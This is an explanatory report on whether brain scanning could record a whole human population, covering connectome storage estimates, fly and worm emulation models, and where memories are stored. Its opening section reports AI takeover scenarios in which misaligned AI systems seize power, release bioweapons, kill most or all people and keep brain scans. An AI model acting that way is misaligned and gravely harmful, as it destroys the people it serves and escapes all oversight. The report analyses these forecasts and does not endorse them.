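# Could a whole human population be recorded by brain scanning?

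## What would it mean to record a whole population, and who expects it?

Recording a person by brain scanning would mean capturing enough of the brain's physical structure to determine what that person remembers, knows and tends to do. Nobody has scanned a human brain in that detail. The suggestion that everyone might be recorded this way comes mostly from writing about AI takeover, in which AI systems with different goals from their makers end up with effectively all power. In some of these accounts, the systems kill most or all people and keep scans of their brains.

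### The claim

The most concrete version is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a narrative forecast with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company and its Chinese rival press on with AI systems that they do not control, and power passes to Consensus-1, a single superintelligent system, meaning one much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours and drones kill the rest. Robots then "scan the victims' brains, placing copies in memory for future study or revival". By 2035 a "memory bank" holds the genomes of all animals and plants, including humans, along with brain scans "when appropriate". A footnote adds that "arguably" only a few people actually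 died, but that is a question about personal identity and doesn't affect whether the scans are possible.

AI 2027 gives no method, rate or duration for the scanning, and covers the scanning of the human species in one sentence. It gives much more detail on the theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, including how many servers the thieves use, how large each stolen fragment is and how fast it can leave the building. In the sentence on scanning, robots go from body to body soon after death, with no step to preserve the brains first. The scenario probably has enough labour for this, since its factories already make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. AI 2027 also warns that its forecasts become much more uncertain after 2026, and more uncertain again once the AI systems in the story outperform the best humans. The brain scans come years after both points.

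In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would kill about half of all people in expectation, with roughly a one in four chance of extinction. Much of his reasoning concerns how little an AI would have to give up to spare people. An AI that means to expand into space could eventually reach so many resources that it would probably lose less than a billionth of them by waiting a month, or even a year. Keeping people only as uploads (digitised brains that a computer can run) might use nearer a trillionth. On this account, the main sacrifice in uploading everyone is the time it takes to round people up and scan them before they die. Greenblatt thought that delay comparable to the time needed to move everyone into shelters, which he put at probably under a year and probably under a month, provided that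 AI and industry are advancing fast by then.

Scanning eight billion people would require about 250 scans a second over a year, or about 3,000 a second over a month. Greenblatt did not derive his figure from any scanning technique, and he was not predicting that an AI would upload everyone. He thought keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources than uploading them, and forced uploading played only a small part in his estimate.

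Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Greenblatt's case came down to two possibilities. An AI might care about people a little, or it might make backups of people and sell them to aliens it met later. Soares acknowledged that backups could happen, but he did not think warnings about the basic danger needed a caveat for them. He thought the outcome was too specific to deserve a high probability, and he expected most routes to it to involve something that most people would call death. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky call the survival scenarios "niche" and judge it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone" in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

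Some people who discuss the idea depict it, some think it would take few resources, and others think it possible but improbable. Their disagreement is almost entirely about what an AI would want. None of them works out whether an AI could make the records or how long that would take. Soares's doubts would apply even if scanning a brain were as easy as taking a photograph. Greenblatt's argument depends on the scanning being quick, but gives no reason to think it would be.

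The accounts also describe different tasks. In *AI 2027*, nearly everyone dies on the same day, before any robot arrives, and eight billion brains start to decay at once. In Greenblatt's account, living people are gathered up first. The machines could then record them as fast as the equipment allowed, limited only by how long the AI was willing to wait. A technique far too slow for the first task might be fast enough for the second.

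### A human brain in numbers

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, if their combined effect is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse down a long, thin fibre. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain, or in a piece of one, and the synapses between them. Neuroscientists commonly think learning works largely by strengthening, weakening, adding and removing synapses, so proposals to record a person usually start from the connectome.

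*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), puts the volume of a human brain at 1 to 1.4 litres, or about 1.2 litres on average. It estimates that the brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, which is about 1,000 to 12,000 synapses per neuron. It puts the number in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, at about 164 trillion. The brain also has about 84 billion non-neuronal cells, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review article. Most of these are glia, which support neurons and affect how they signal.

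The figure of 86 billion neurons is less certain than its popularity suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a 2009 study of four brains, all from men aged between 50 and 71. The mean was 86.1 billion and the standard deviation 8.1 billion. With only four brains, the 95% margin of error on the mean is 3.18 × 8.1 / √4, or about 13 billion, so the data are consistent with an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study applied the same counting method to five women aged 71 to 84 and found a mean of 67 billion, with a range for the average of about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely finds that age, sex and brain size all fail to explain the gap convincingly. Among the five women, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons.

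Counts also vary a great deal between individuals. The review of human brain uniqueness cites three studies of the cerebral cortex in which the highest count was about twice the lowest, or more. Anyone recording a population would therefore have to measure each brain rather than assume a standard number of parts.

The uncertainty matters less than it may seem for scanning time, because a microscope has to cover all of the tissue, however dense with neurons it is. Scanning time therefore depends on the tissue's volume, which is well known. Eight billion brains of 1.2 litres each would fill a cube a little over 210 metres on a side. They would contain at least 8 × 10²³ synapses, each too small for an ordinary light microscope to resolve.

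### Emulation and imitation

Training a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on a person's diary, letters and messages would be a much easier way to produce something that behaves like them, without scanning their brain. Zanichelli and colleagues use the diary example to explain a distinction from the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation, in their usage, matches a system's outputs given the same inputs, by any method. An emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

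The model trained on a diary is a simulation. It learns the statistical patterns of the text and may reproduce the author's style and opinions very well. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would recall the memory, because it would contain a counterpart of whatever physical trace held the memory in the brain, or it would report that there was no such memory. More training on the same diary does not help, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

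Kokotajlo and colleagues describe copies made from the brain itself, and Greenblatt's uploads also have the brain as their source. A copy that could one day be revived has to support an emulation. An AI that had taken over the world could also imitate most people without touching their bodies, using the messages, photographs and search histories it would presumably already have, but neither source is describing that kind of imitation.

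What it means to record a brain depends heavily on the chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models along seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the connections, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, and whether connections can change with experience. They count a model as covering a "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. They also define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have to count as an emulation, and stress that a model can meet this standard and still be a poor likeness of the brain it came from. They regard how much detail a faithful likeness needs as a central, unresolved question. Nobody knows, for instance, how much depends on particular proteins, on glia, or on the chemicals that spread through brain tissue and alter the behaviour of many neurons at once.

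### Preserving, scanning and running

The sentence about robots scanning brains combines three tasks that differ in difficulty and urgency. Preserving a brain means using chemicals, cold or both to stop its decay and hold its structure in place. Scanning records the preserved brain as data. Running the data means building a working model from it, which requires rules for how each kind of neuron and synapse behaves.

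Successfully scanning a brain does not guarantee a working simulation of it. Researchers published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, in 1986. Nearly forty years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reported models that reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but found no model of any animal that did well on all the dimensions they scored.

A wiring diagram does not determine many quantities, such as how strongly a given synapse acts or how readily a given neuron fires. Researchers estimate these by recording the activity of living brains, and they use the same kind of recordings to check whether a finished model behaves as it should. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the robots reach the brains after death, so they cannot make such recordings. How a person's neurons behaved would have to be inferred from structure and chemistry alone, and according to Zanichelli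 and colleagues, inferring function from structure is an unsolved problem. In Greenblatt's version, people are still alive, so measurements could be taken before the scan.

A record does not have to run, however. Someone who wants only to keep the option of reviving people later needs a preserved brain, or a preserved brain and a scan of it, just as an archive can keep a tape it has no machine to play. But it is hard to know that nothing essential is missing. Electron microscopy, the method behind nearly all existing connectomes, shows the shapes of cells and synapses in fine detail but shows little about which molecules are where. If those molecules turn out to matter, scans of a population made this way would be incomplete, and nobody could tell from the images. The gap would be discovered only when someone ran a scan and it failed to behave like a person, or when animal research established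 which details a model needs.

That makes it risky to scan a brain and discard the tissue before anyone can run the result. It would be safer to preserve the brains first and scan them once the requirements are known. Preservation would have to keep up with death and decay, but scanning could take as long as the stored tissue lasts. *AI 2027* does not explicitly describe this slower process, but it is compatible with it. The deaths come in mid-2030, and the story does not mention the memory bank until its description of the world in 2035.

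## How much information sets one person's brain apart?

The size of the record depends mostly on how much detail it has to hold. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list John Fiala presented at an Oxford workshop the year before. Level 1 describes a brain as modules that process information, which would require a deep understanding of what each part computes. Level 11 tracks quantum interactions in and between molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the storage one human brain would need for levels 2 through 10.

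### The ladder of detail

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a byte is eight bits. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, a petabyte is a thousand terabytes, an exabyte is a thousand petabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes. From level 4 down, each level includes the information in the level above it and adds finer detail.

| Level | What a scan would have to record | Storage for one brain |
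|---|---|---|
| 2. Brain regions | Connections among about 100,000 regions | 30 megabytes |
| 3. Populations | Connections and average activity of about 100 million groups of neurons | 50 terabytes |
| 4. Spiking neurons | Every neuron's connections and firing properties, and the state of each synapse | 8 petabytes |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations and voltages in small compartments of each cell | 10 petabytes |
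| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each compartment | 1 exabyte |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is | 10 exabytes |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units | 100 exabytes |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those units lie inside the cell | 1 zettabyte |
| 10. Single molecules | The type, position and velocity of every molecule | 310,000 zettabytes |

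Each estimate multiplies a rough count of items by a rough number of bytes for each item. At level 4, for example, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ connections of eight bytes each. They were estimating the storage needed for a running model, so from level 5 they included momentary voltages and currents, which a scan of a dead brain could not supply.

Models at levels 2 and 3 need little storage but probably can't be used to tell people apart. Sandberg and Bostrom treat the connections among regions as common to the species, and level 3 averages over groups of neurons. Fiala thought capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, and probably level 6 or lower to include everything that ion channels and proteins contribute. In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus appeared to be between levels 4 and 6. Two people were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected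 that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

These were opinions, and the workshop had no experiment that could settle them. Randal Koene, a participant, later complained in MIRI's interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) that the project had dealt almost entirely with acquiring structural data. He said it had not explained how to work out the rules of an unknown system, a problem he considered fundamental to choosing a level.

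Recording a brain in less than atomic detail relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that large-scale behaviour does not depend on the fine details beneath it. Computers have this property, so someone can reproduce a program exactly by tracking its ones and zeros, without modelling the current in each transistor. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies change the large ones. If brains lacked scale separation at every level, emulation would be infeasible.

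### A petabyte of wiring

Suppose level 4 is enough and the record needs only each synapse's target and strength. If the list groups synapses by sending neuron, each entry has to identify only the receiving neuron. Identifying one of *N* equally likely neurons takes log₂ *N* bits, which is about 36.3 bits for 86 billion neurons. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* uses this standard formula to bound how much a synapse can store through its choice of target.

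A synapse's strength takes far fewer bits to record. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated the number from a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories. They looked for places where one axon, a neuron's output fibre, makes two synapses on the same dendrite, a branch that receives signals. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so they should match in strength if experience sets strength precisely.

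The block contained ten usable pairs, and Bartol and colleagues added seven from two other animals. They compared the volumes of the spines, small knobs on the dendrite whose size correlates closely with synaptic strength. Volumes typically varied by only about 8% within a pair, but the largest spine in the whole sample was about 60 times the size of the smallest. About 26 sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer must tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

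Seventeen pairs of rat synapses are weak evidence about the human brain, but the total barely depends on them. Recording each synapse's target and strength takes 41 bits, or about five bytes, and the target accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that. The whole record would take up about half a petabyte for 100 trillion synapses, or five petabytes for 1,000 trillion.

Other choices change the figure, but those considered here keep it within a factor of about fifteen of a petabyte. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) distinguishes a record of only which neurons connect from fuller records that add each synapse's location and dimensions. Giving every synapse a position on a 10-nanometre grid would take another 70 bits, for a total of 1.4 to 14 petabytes. Shorter codes for nearby targets would save space. In one whole-brain model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, only about 29%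 of connections in the cortex and about 13% in the cerebellum leave their own region. Identifying a synapse's target among a million plausible neurons, rather than all 86 billion, takes only 20 bits.

### Why the images are so much larger

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that raw images of the same brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. At that resolution, a 1.2-litre brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, and they allow two bytes for each. The images would therefore be about half a million to five million times larger than the list of synapses.

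That works out at 1.2 million to 12 million voxels per synapse to obtain five bytes. So many are needed because a close-up of a synapse shows that two fibres meet, but usually not which neurons they belong to. To find out, software has to follow each fibre back to its cell body, possibly through centimetres of tissue, and it can lose the fibre at a gap in the images. The thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, so the voxels have to be small along the whole route. Once the software has traced the route, the list only has to include the identity of the neuron at the end.

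Existing data show a similar ratio. Scanning about one cubic millimetre of human cortex produced 1.4 petabytes of images, in which software found about 150 million synapses. Storing those synapses at five bytes each would take less than a gigabyte, nearly two million times less than the images.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that compresses electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction. At that ratio, the images of a whole human brain would take up about 20 exabytes, still thousands of times more than the map. Deleting the images once the map was finished would free that space, but Zanichelli and colleagues think that for the first whole brains it will probably be essential to keep enough raw data to show structures inside the cell, in case they are needed for a model.

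### What a person learns in a lifetime

Estimates based on behaviour are far smaller. In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, estimated how much people retain without relying on the number of synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that he analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would show up. Comparison with people who had never seen the material allowed for good guessing.

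Landauer divided the amount people remembered by the time they had spent studying, and got close to two bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and points out that it omits skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer limited the claim in the title of a 1988 follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

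*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) makes a more generous calculation, based on how fast people can take in or act on information. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about ten bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. At ten bits a second, a person who never slept and lived to 100 would absorb about 32 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. At the champion's rate, the total would be about 7 gigabytes.

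The rate counts only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing because it does not change the text. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the figure of ten bits a second for conscious tasks, but told the *New York Times* (Zimmer 2024) that the unconscious control of the body would give a much higher one. This is a good objection to using the figure as a measure of everything the brain does, but a weaker one to the estimate of memory, because a walker probably has no use for most of the signals that control a step once it is over.

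Experience might also shape the brain without passing through conscious perception. Zheng and Meister consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, which partly rewired their visual cortex. The kittens saw edges at orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the full 180. Learning that change perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits, however many synapses change. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing proposal for how the brain could take in a large amount of information unconsciously, though they allow that it is possible.

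### Small content, large scan

The petabyte is the length of a full description of the wiring, including any features that make no difference to the person, while the gigabytes are an estimate of what the person learned from the world. Spread over 100 trillion synapses, 4 gigabytes is about one bit for every 3,000 synapses. Zheng and Meister note that this leaves ample room for the brain to store the same memory many times over, and for its learning rules to use synapses wastefully. Merkle adds that not every synapse need contribute to memory.

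The smaller figure may also leave out part of what makes a brain individual. Zheng and Meister count two sources of information, the genes and the senses. Chance events during development could be a third, though nobody knows how many bits they would add. Zanichelli and colleagues report that genetically identical fruit flies have individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right, that last for days. If human temperament depends partly on similar chance differences in wiring, someone's genome and a complete record of their experiences would not be enough to recover it.

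Even if the information that sets one person's brain apart amounts to only a few gigabytes, a scanner cannot collect just those gigabytes, because nobody knows which synapses carry them or in what code. It has to record all the synapses, including those that don't matter.

Asking people what they remember would be slow as well. At ten bits a second, a person would need more than three years of nonstop talking to report even a billion bits, and about a century to report 4 gigabytes. Asking would also miss whatever people cannot put into words.

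### What all human brains share

An archive could store what all people have in common just once. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the units of its code, each of which takes two bits to store. Zheng and Meister therefore conclude that the genome contributes at most about 0.8 gigabytes of information to the brain, and they call even that a vast overestimate. People differ at only a tiny fraction of these bases, so a list of one person's differences from a standard genome would take up much less space.

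The genome is also far too short to list a brain's connections. At five bytes per synapse, it could list only about 150 million of them, so it has to specify wiring through general rules. The human retina, for example, has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types. Cells of each type are spread evenly across it, and a cell's type determines which other types it connects to. A change to a single gene can therefore alter the same small circuit in thousands of places.

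An archive could store rules like these once for the whole species, along with a standard atlas of brain regions and models of how each cell type behaves. For each person, it would then store the genome and any differences between the actual wiring and the rules' predictions. If the rules predicted 90% of the information in the wiring, a petabyte would shrink to about a tenth of a petabyte.

Nobody has measured what proportion of the information in a brain is specific to one person. Doing so would require detailed maps of several brains from the same species, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the variation between individual mice as still unquantified. Comparison is easier in fruit flies, where many types of neuron have one cell on each side of the brain, so researchers can match individual cells across animals. A human retina has thousands of cells of a typical type, so a given cell in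 one person may have no specific counterpart in another.

Predictable wiring would reduce storage but save little scanning time, because a microscope has to image a synapse to check whether it matches the prediction. Predicting where molecules lie may reduce measurement more. Zanichelli and colleagues describe software, trained on mouse brain tissue, that accurately predicted the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the tissue's structure alone in samples it was not trained on. If such a prediction holds from one brain to the next, technicians could skip the stain for that protein and image only the structure.

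## Is a connectome with synaptic detail enough to specify a mind?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether a petabyte-sized list of a brain's synapses, including their targets and strengths, would determine what a person remembers and how they behave. Some doubt that the wiring contains this information. Others think it might, but say that nobody yet knows how to build a working model from it.

### Memory in a silent brain

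A scan of a dead brain can capture long-term memory only if that memory doesn't need constant electrical activity. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which surgeons cool a patient enough that they can stop the blood flow for a while. The brain's electrical activity stops and later resumes. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, report that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Some avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold have also kept their memories.

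Drug experiments on animals also support this view. According to *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), temporarily blocking the production of new proteins disrupts a memory if done during training or soon after, but does not affect recall if done six or more days later. Roundworms have also kept a learned behaviour after researchers vitrified them (cooled them to a glass-like solid without ice crystals) and revived them. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), which shares an author with the roundworm experiment, acknowledges that no independent group has replicated the result.

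So some stable physical structure probably holds old memories, but these observations don't identify it. In the cold, the spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear, and they come back in the same places when the tissue warms up. This makes spines, the obvious candidate, less certain, because something else must keep a record of where they were, at least for a while.

The petabyte estimate also assumes that an image of a synapse reveals its strength. Simone Holler and colleagues tested this in slices of mouse neocortex in a study published in 2021. The University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength* describes how they put glass electrodes into two neighbouring neurons, made one fire and measured the response in the other. They had also filled both cells with dye so they could find the synapses between them under an electron microscope and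 measure their size. Larger synapses produced stronger responses.

A synapse's structure is a useful but imprecise guide to its strength. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, write that synapse size and cell type together predict a substantial fraction of the variation in response for some classes of synapse, but that similar-looking synapses can behave differently. Synapses also change size spontaneously. According to *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a 2020 review, these changes have led some theorists to look for memory in the connections of a whole network instead of in single synapses. If they are right, a scan could misjudge the strengths of many individual synapses without losing the memory.

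### Predicting a fly's circuits from its wiring

The fruit fly has a complete brain connectome, so researchers can build a model from the wiring and check it against living flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this for about 127,400 neurons, using one of the simplest neuron models that biologists consider plausible. Each neuron has a voltage *v* following 20 ms × d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* + 52 mV), where *g* is the recent input from other neurons, which fades within several milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to −52 millivolts. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets.

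When a neuron fires, it changes *g* in each neuron it contacts, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Whether the change is positive or negative depends on the sending neuron's neurotransmitter, which software had predicted. Shiu and colleagues left one number free, the effect of a single synapse, and took every other quantity from earlier work.

In every simulation, switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Randomly shuffling the connection weights reduced this to 1 simulation in 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

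In the largest test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for the same movement. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not cause it, 4 did. The model was right for 95% of the types, though predicting that no type would cause the movement would have been right for 87%. Its success with the 11 positive predictions is more impressive, because only 14 of the 106 types caused the movement. Of all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were consistent with experiment, or 84% excluding this screen.

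Some of the model's correct predictions were hard to guess from a glance at the wiring. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The second group's effect is probably weaker because it also excites three inhibitory neurons, although nobody has tested this explanation in a fly.

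The model handled inhibitory neurons badly, because all its neurons are silent at rest and inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. It also got a cell type called Usnea wrong. Neurons need a particular gene to make neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules. When the researchers disabled that gene only in Usnea cells, flies behaved as if those cells were switched off. Usnea probably works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

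Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, instead estimated the missing quantities by training a simulated network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity. The network modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The connectome fixed which neurons connected and how many synapses they shared. Training set the remaining 734 parameters, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds.

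They repeated the training 50 times and compared the ten best-performing models with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and identified the types known to detect the direction of motion. Models with the real wiring but random parameters still predicted the responses to light and dark well, but predicted direction detection poorly. Models that were trained on the task but given only data on which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly.

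The method worked because the researchers knew what the circuit was for. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* quotes the neuroscientist Ila Fiete as saying that, for most of the brain, nobody knows exactly what the circuits do. A scan of a whole person would not include this information.

Both models also concern abilities that practically every fly has. Lappalainen and colleagues used an idealised wiring pattern, repeated 721 times across the visual field, instead of the exact wiring of one animal. Neither team tried to recover anything that a particular fly had learned. The models are good evidence that wiring reveals a lot about how a circuit works, but they provide little evidence about whether wiring also preserves an individual's memories.

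### An embodied fly that cannot learn

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Eon's *Announcement* (2026) called it an "uploaded fly" with "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues' 164 predictions had the same success rate, and about two-thirds of them concerned a single movement of the proboscis. Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.

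Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, is more cautious. The brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues, joined to the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues. The body is an existing simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software sends touch and taste signals from the body to the brain, and sends back the activity of a few output neurons. A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body, and Eon uses only a handful of them. Each sets the direction or speed for a controller that has already learned to imitate a real fly's movements. Eon calls the visual input "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

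The virtual fly can't learn or form long-term memories because the strengths of its synapses never change. It also has no hunger, hormones or arousal to alter its responses. Eon itself warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

Two weeks after the announcement, a University of Washington team showed that a realistic walk proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a roundworm's 302 neurons to the body of a virtual fly. They wired signals from the fly's 148 body sensors at random into the worm's sensory neurons, then trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's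 brain, because all the learning took place in the added network.

The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga made the same criticism of Eon's fly in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a news article in The Transmitter. Shiu agreed in the article that the fly was "not a full blown copy". The article reports that Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, but Eon's own account describes connections chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Either way, the controllers coordinate the legs. The criticism applies much less to the original brain model, which had no trained parts and failed when the researchers shuffled its wiring.

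### The worm's missing parameters

Failed attempts to emulate the roundworm, whose connectome dates from 1986, suggest that wiring alone is not enough. A 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk describes these attempts. A Japanese project in 2004 produced a model that reacted to a poke on the head, but its makers had used machine learning to find parameters that gave the right reaction, since nobody had measured the real ones. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was working on another attempt, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012.

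The article's explanation is a lack of data about how each neuron behaves. For decades the only way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach an electrode to it, and a skilled experimenter could measure about three neurons at once. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. That is probably true of the 1986 diagram. But the history is weaker evidence against a scan that also records molecules, because nobody has tried to simulate a worm from one.

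Direct measurement gives a stronger argument. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while imaging the activity of the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals did not match predictions based on the anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from extrasynaptic signalling, in which chemicals released by one neuron affect others with no synapse between them. A list of synapses leaves out these routes, though a scan could recover some of them if it recorded which cells release each chemical and which have receptors for it.

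Inferring a circuit's properties from its activity is also mathematically ambiguous. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit that drives rhythmic movements in a crustacean's stomach, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the neurons. Very different combinations could produce almost identical rhythms. Kording and colleagues cite this kind of ambiguity as a reason why recording more of the same activity will not reveal the underlying parameters.

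If many settings produce the same behaviour, an emulation may not need exactly the right one. But settings that match under some conditions may differ under others, for example when a hormone or a drug changes the neurons. To be a good copy, a model would have to match the person under those conditions too, not only on the day of the scan.

A wiring diagram omits much of what sets these parameters. A neuron's excitability depends on how many ion channels of each type it has and where they are. A synapse's effect depends on which kinds of receptor it contains, how those receptors have been chemically changed, and how precisely they line up with the sites where the other cell releases neurotransmitter. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole groups of neurons respond, shift these properties from hour to hour.

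### Could the memory be inside the cell?

A minority of researchers think neurons store memories mainly in molecules inside the cell, and that synapses do more to retrieve memories than to hold them. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list candidate mechanisms including chemical changes to proteins, changes in ion channels that make a whole neuron easier to excite, and epigenetic marks, which are chemical tags that affect how active a gene is.

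Two experiments are often cited for this view. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues at Lund University trained single Purkinje cells (large neurons in the cerebellum) in ferrets. They stimulated each cell's input fibres directly, and the cell learned to change its firing at a particular delay after the signal, although nothing in the signal marked that delay. The timing survived when the researchers blocked nearby neurons with drugs, so they concluded that the timing mechanism was inside the cell.

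In 2018 David Glanzman's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave sea slugs a series of electric shocks, which made them more sensitive to touch. The group then extracted RNA, a molecule that carries and regulates genetic instructions, from the slugs' nervous systems and injected it into slugs that had never been shocked. These slugs also became more sensitive. The effect disappeared when the researchers blocked one type of epigenetic mark.

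The slug experiment is far from showing that RNA stores memories of the kind people care about. Becoming jumpier is a general change in responsiveness that could take as little as one bit to describe. An injection could cause this by making sensory neurons more excitable, without containing any record of what happened to the first animal. The ferret result is harder to dismiss, because a delay is a specific thing to learn. It shows that a neuron can store something a list of synaptic strengths would omit, but not that memories of events or facts work the same way.

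Experiments on mice suggest that memories are stored in the pattern of connections between neurons. In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues taught mice to fear a particular cage, then gave them a drug that blocks protein production. The mice later seemed to have forgotten, and the neurons that had been active during learning lacked the stronger synapses that normally follow it. Yet when the researchers activated those neurons with light, the mice froze in fear. The neurons had kept their pattern of connections to one another. Ryan and colleagues proposed that this pattern stores the memory, while stronger synapses help to retrieve it.

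McKenzie and colleagues also argue that only electrical signals running through the connectome are fast enough to explain how people can recall an old memory in less than a second, using brain regions centimetres apart. This is convincing about recall, but it does not establish where the memory is stored between recalls, since the molecules inside each cell could still determine how the cell responds when the signal arrives.

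If the minority is right, scanning becomes harder but not necessarily impossible. The proposed molecules are physical structures, and a scan that labelled the right ones could in principle record them. Epigenetic marks would probably be the hardest to record, because a scanner would have to read chemical tags along the DNA of billions of cells.

### Translating structure into dynamics

Kording and colleagues propose a way to find out how much a richer scan would reveal. They would start with molecularly annotated ultrastructure, which is the fine structure of cells with labels showing which molecules are where. They want to train software to convert this into the numbers a simulation needs, such as the strength and speed of each synapse. They call the software a compiler, after the programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions.

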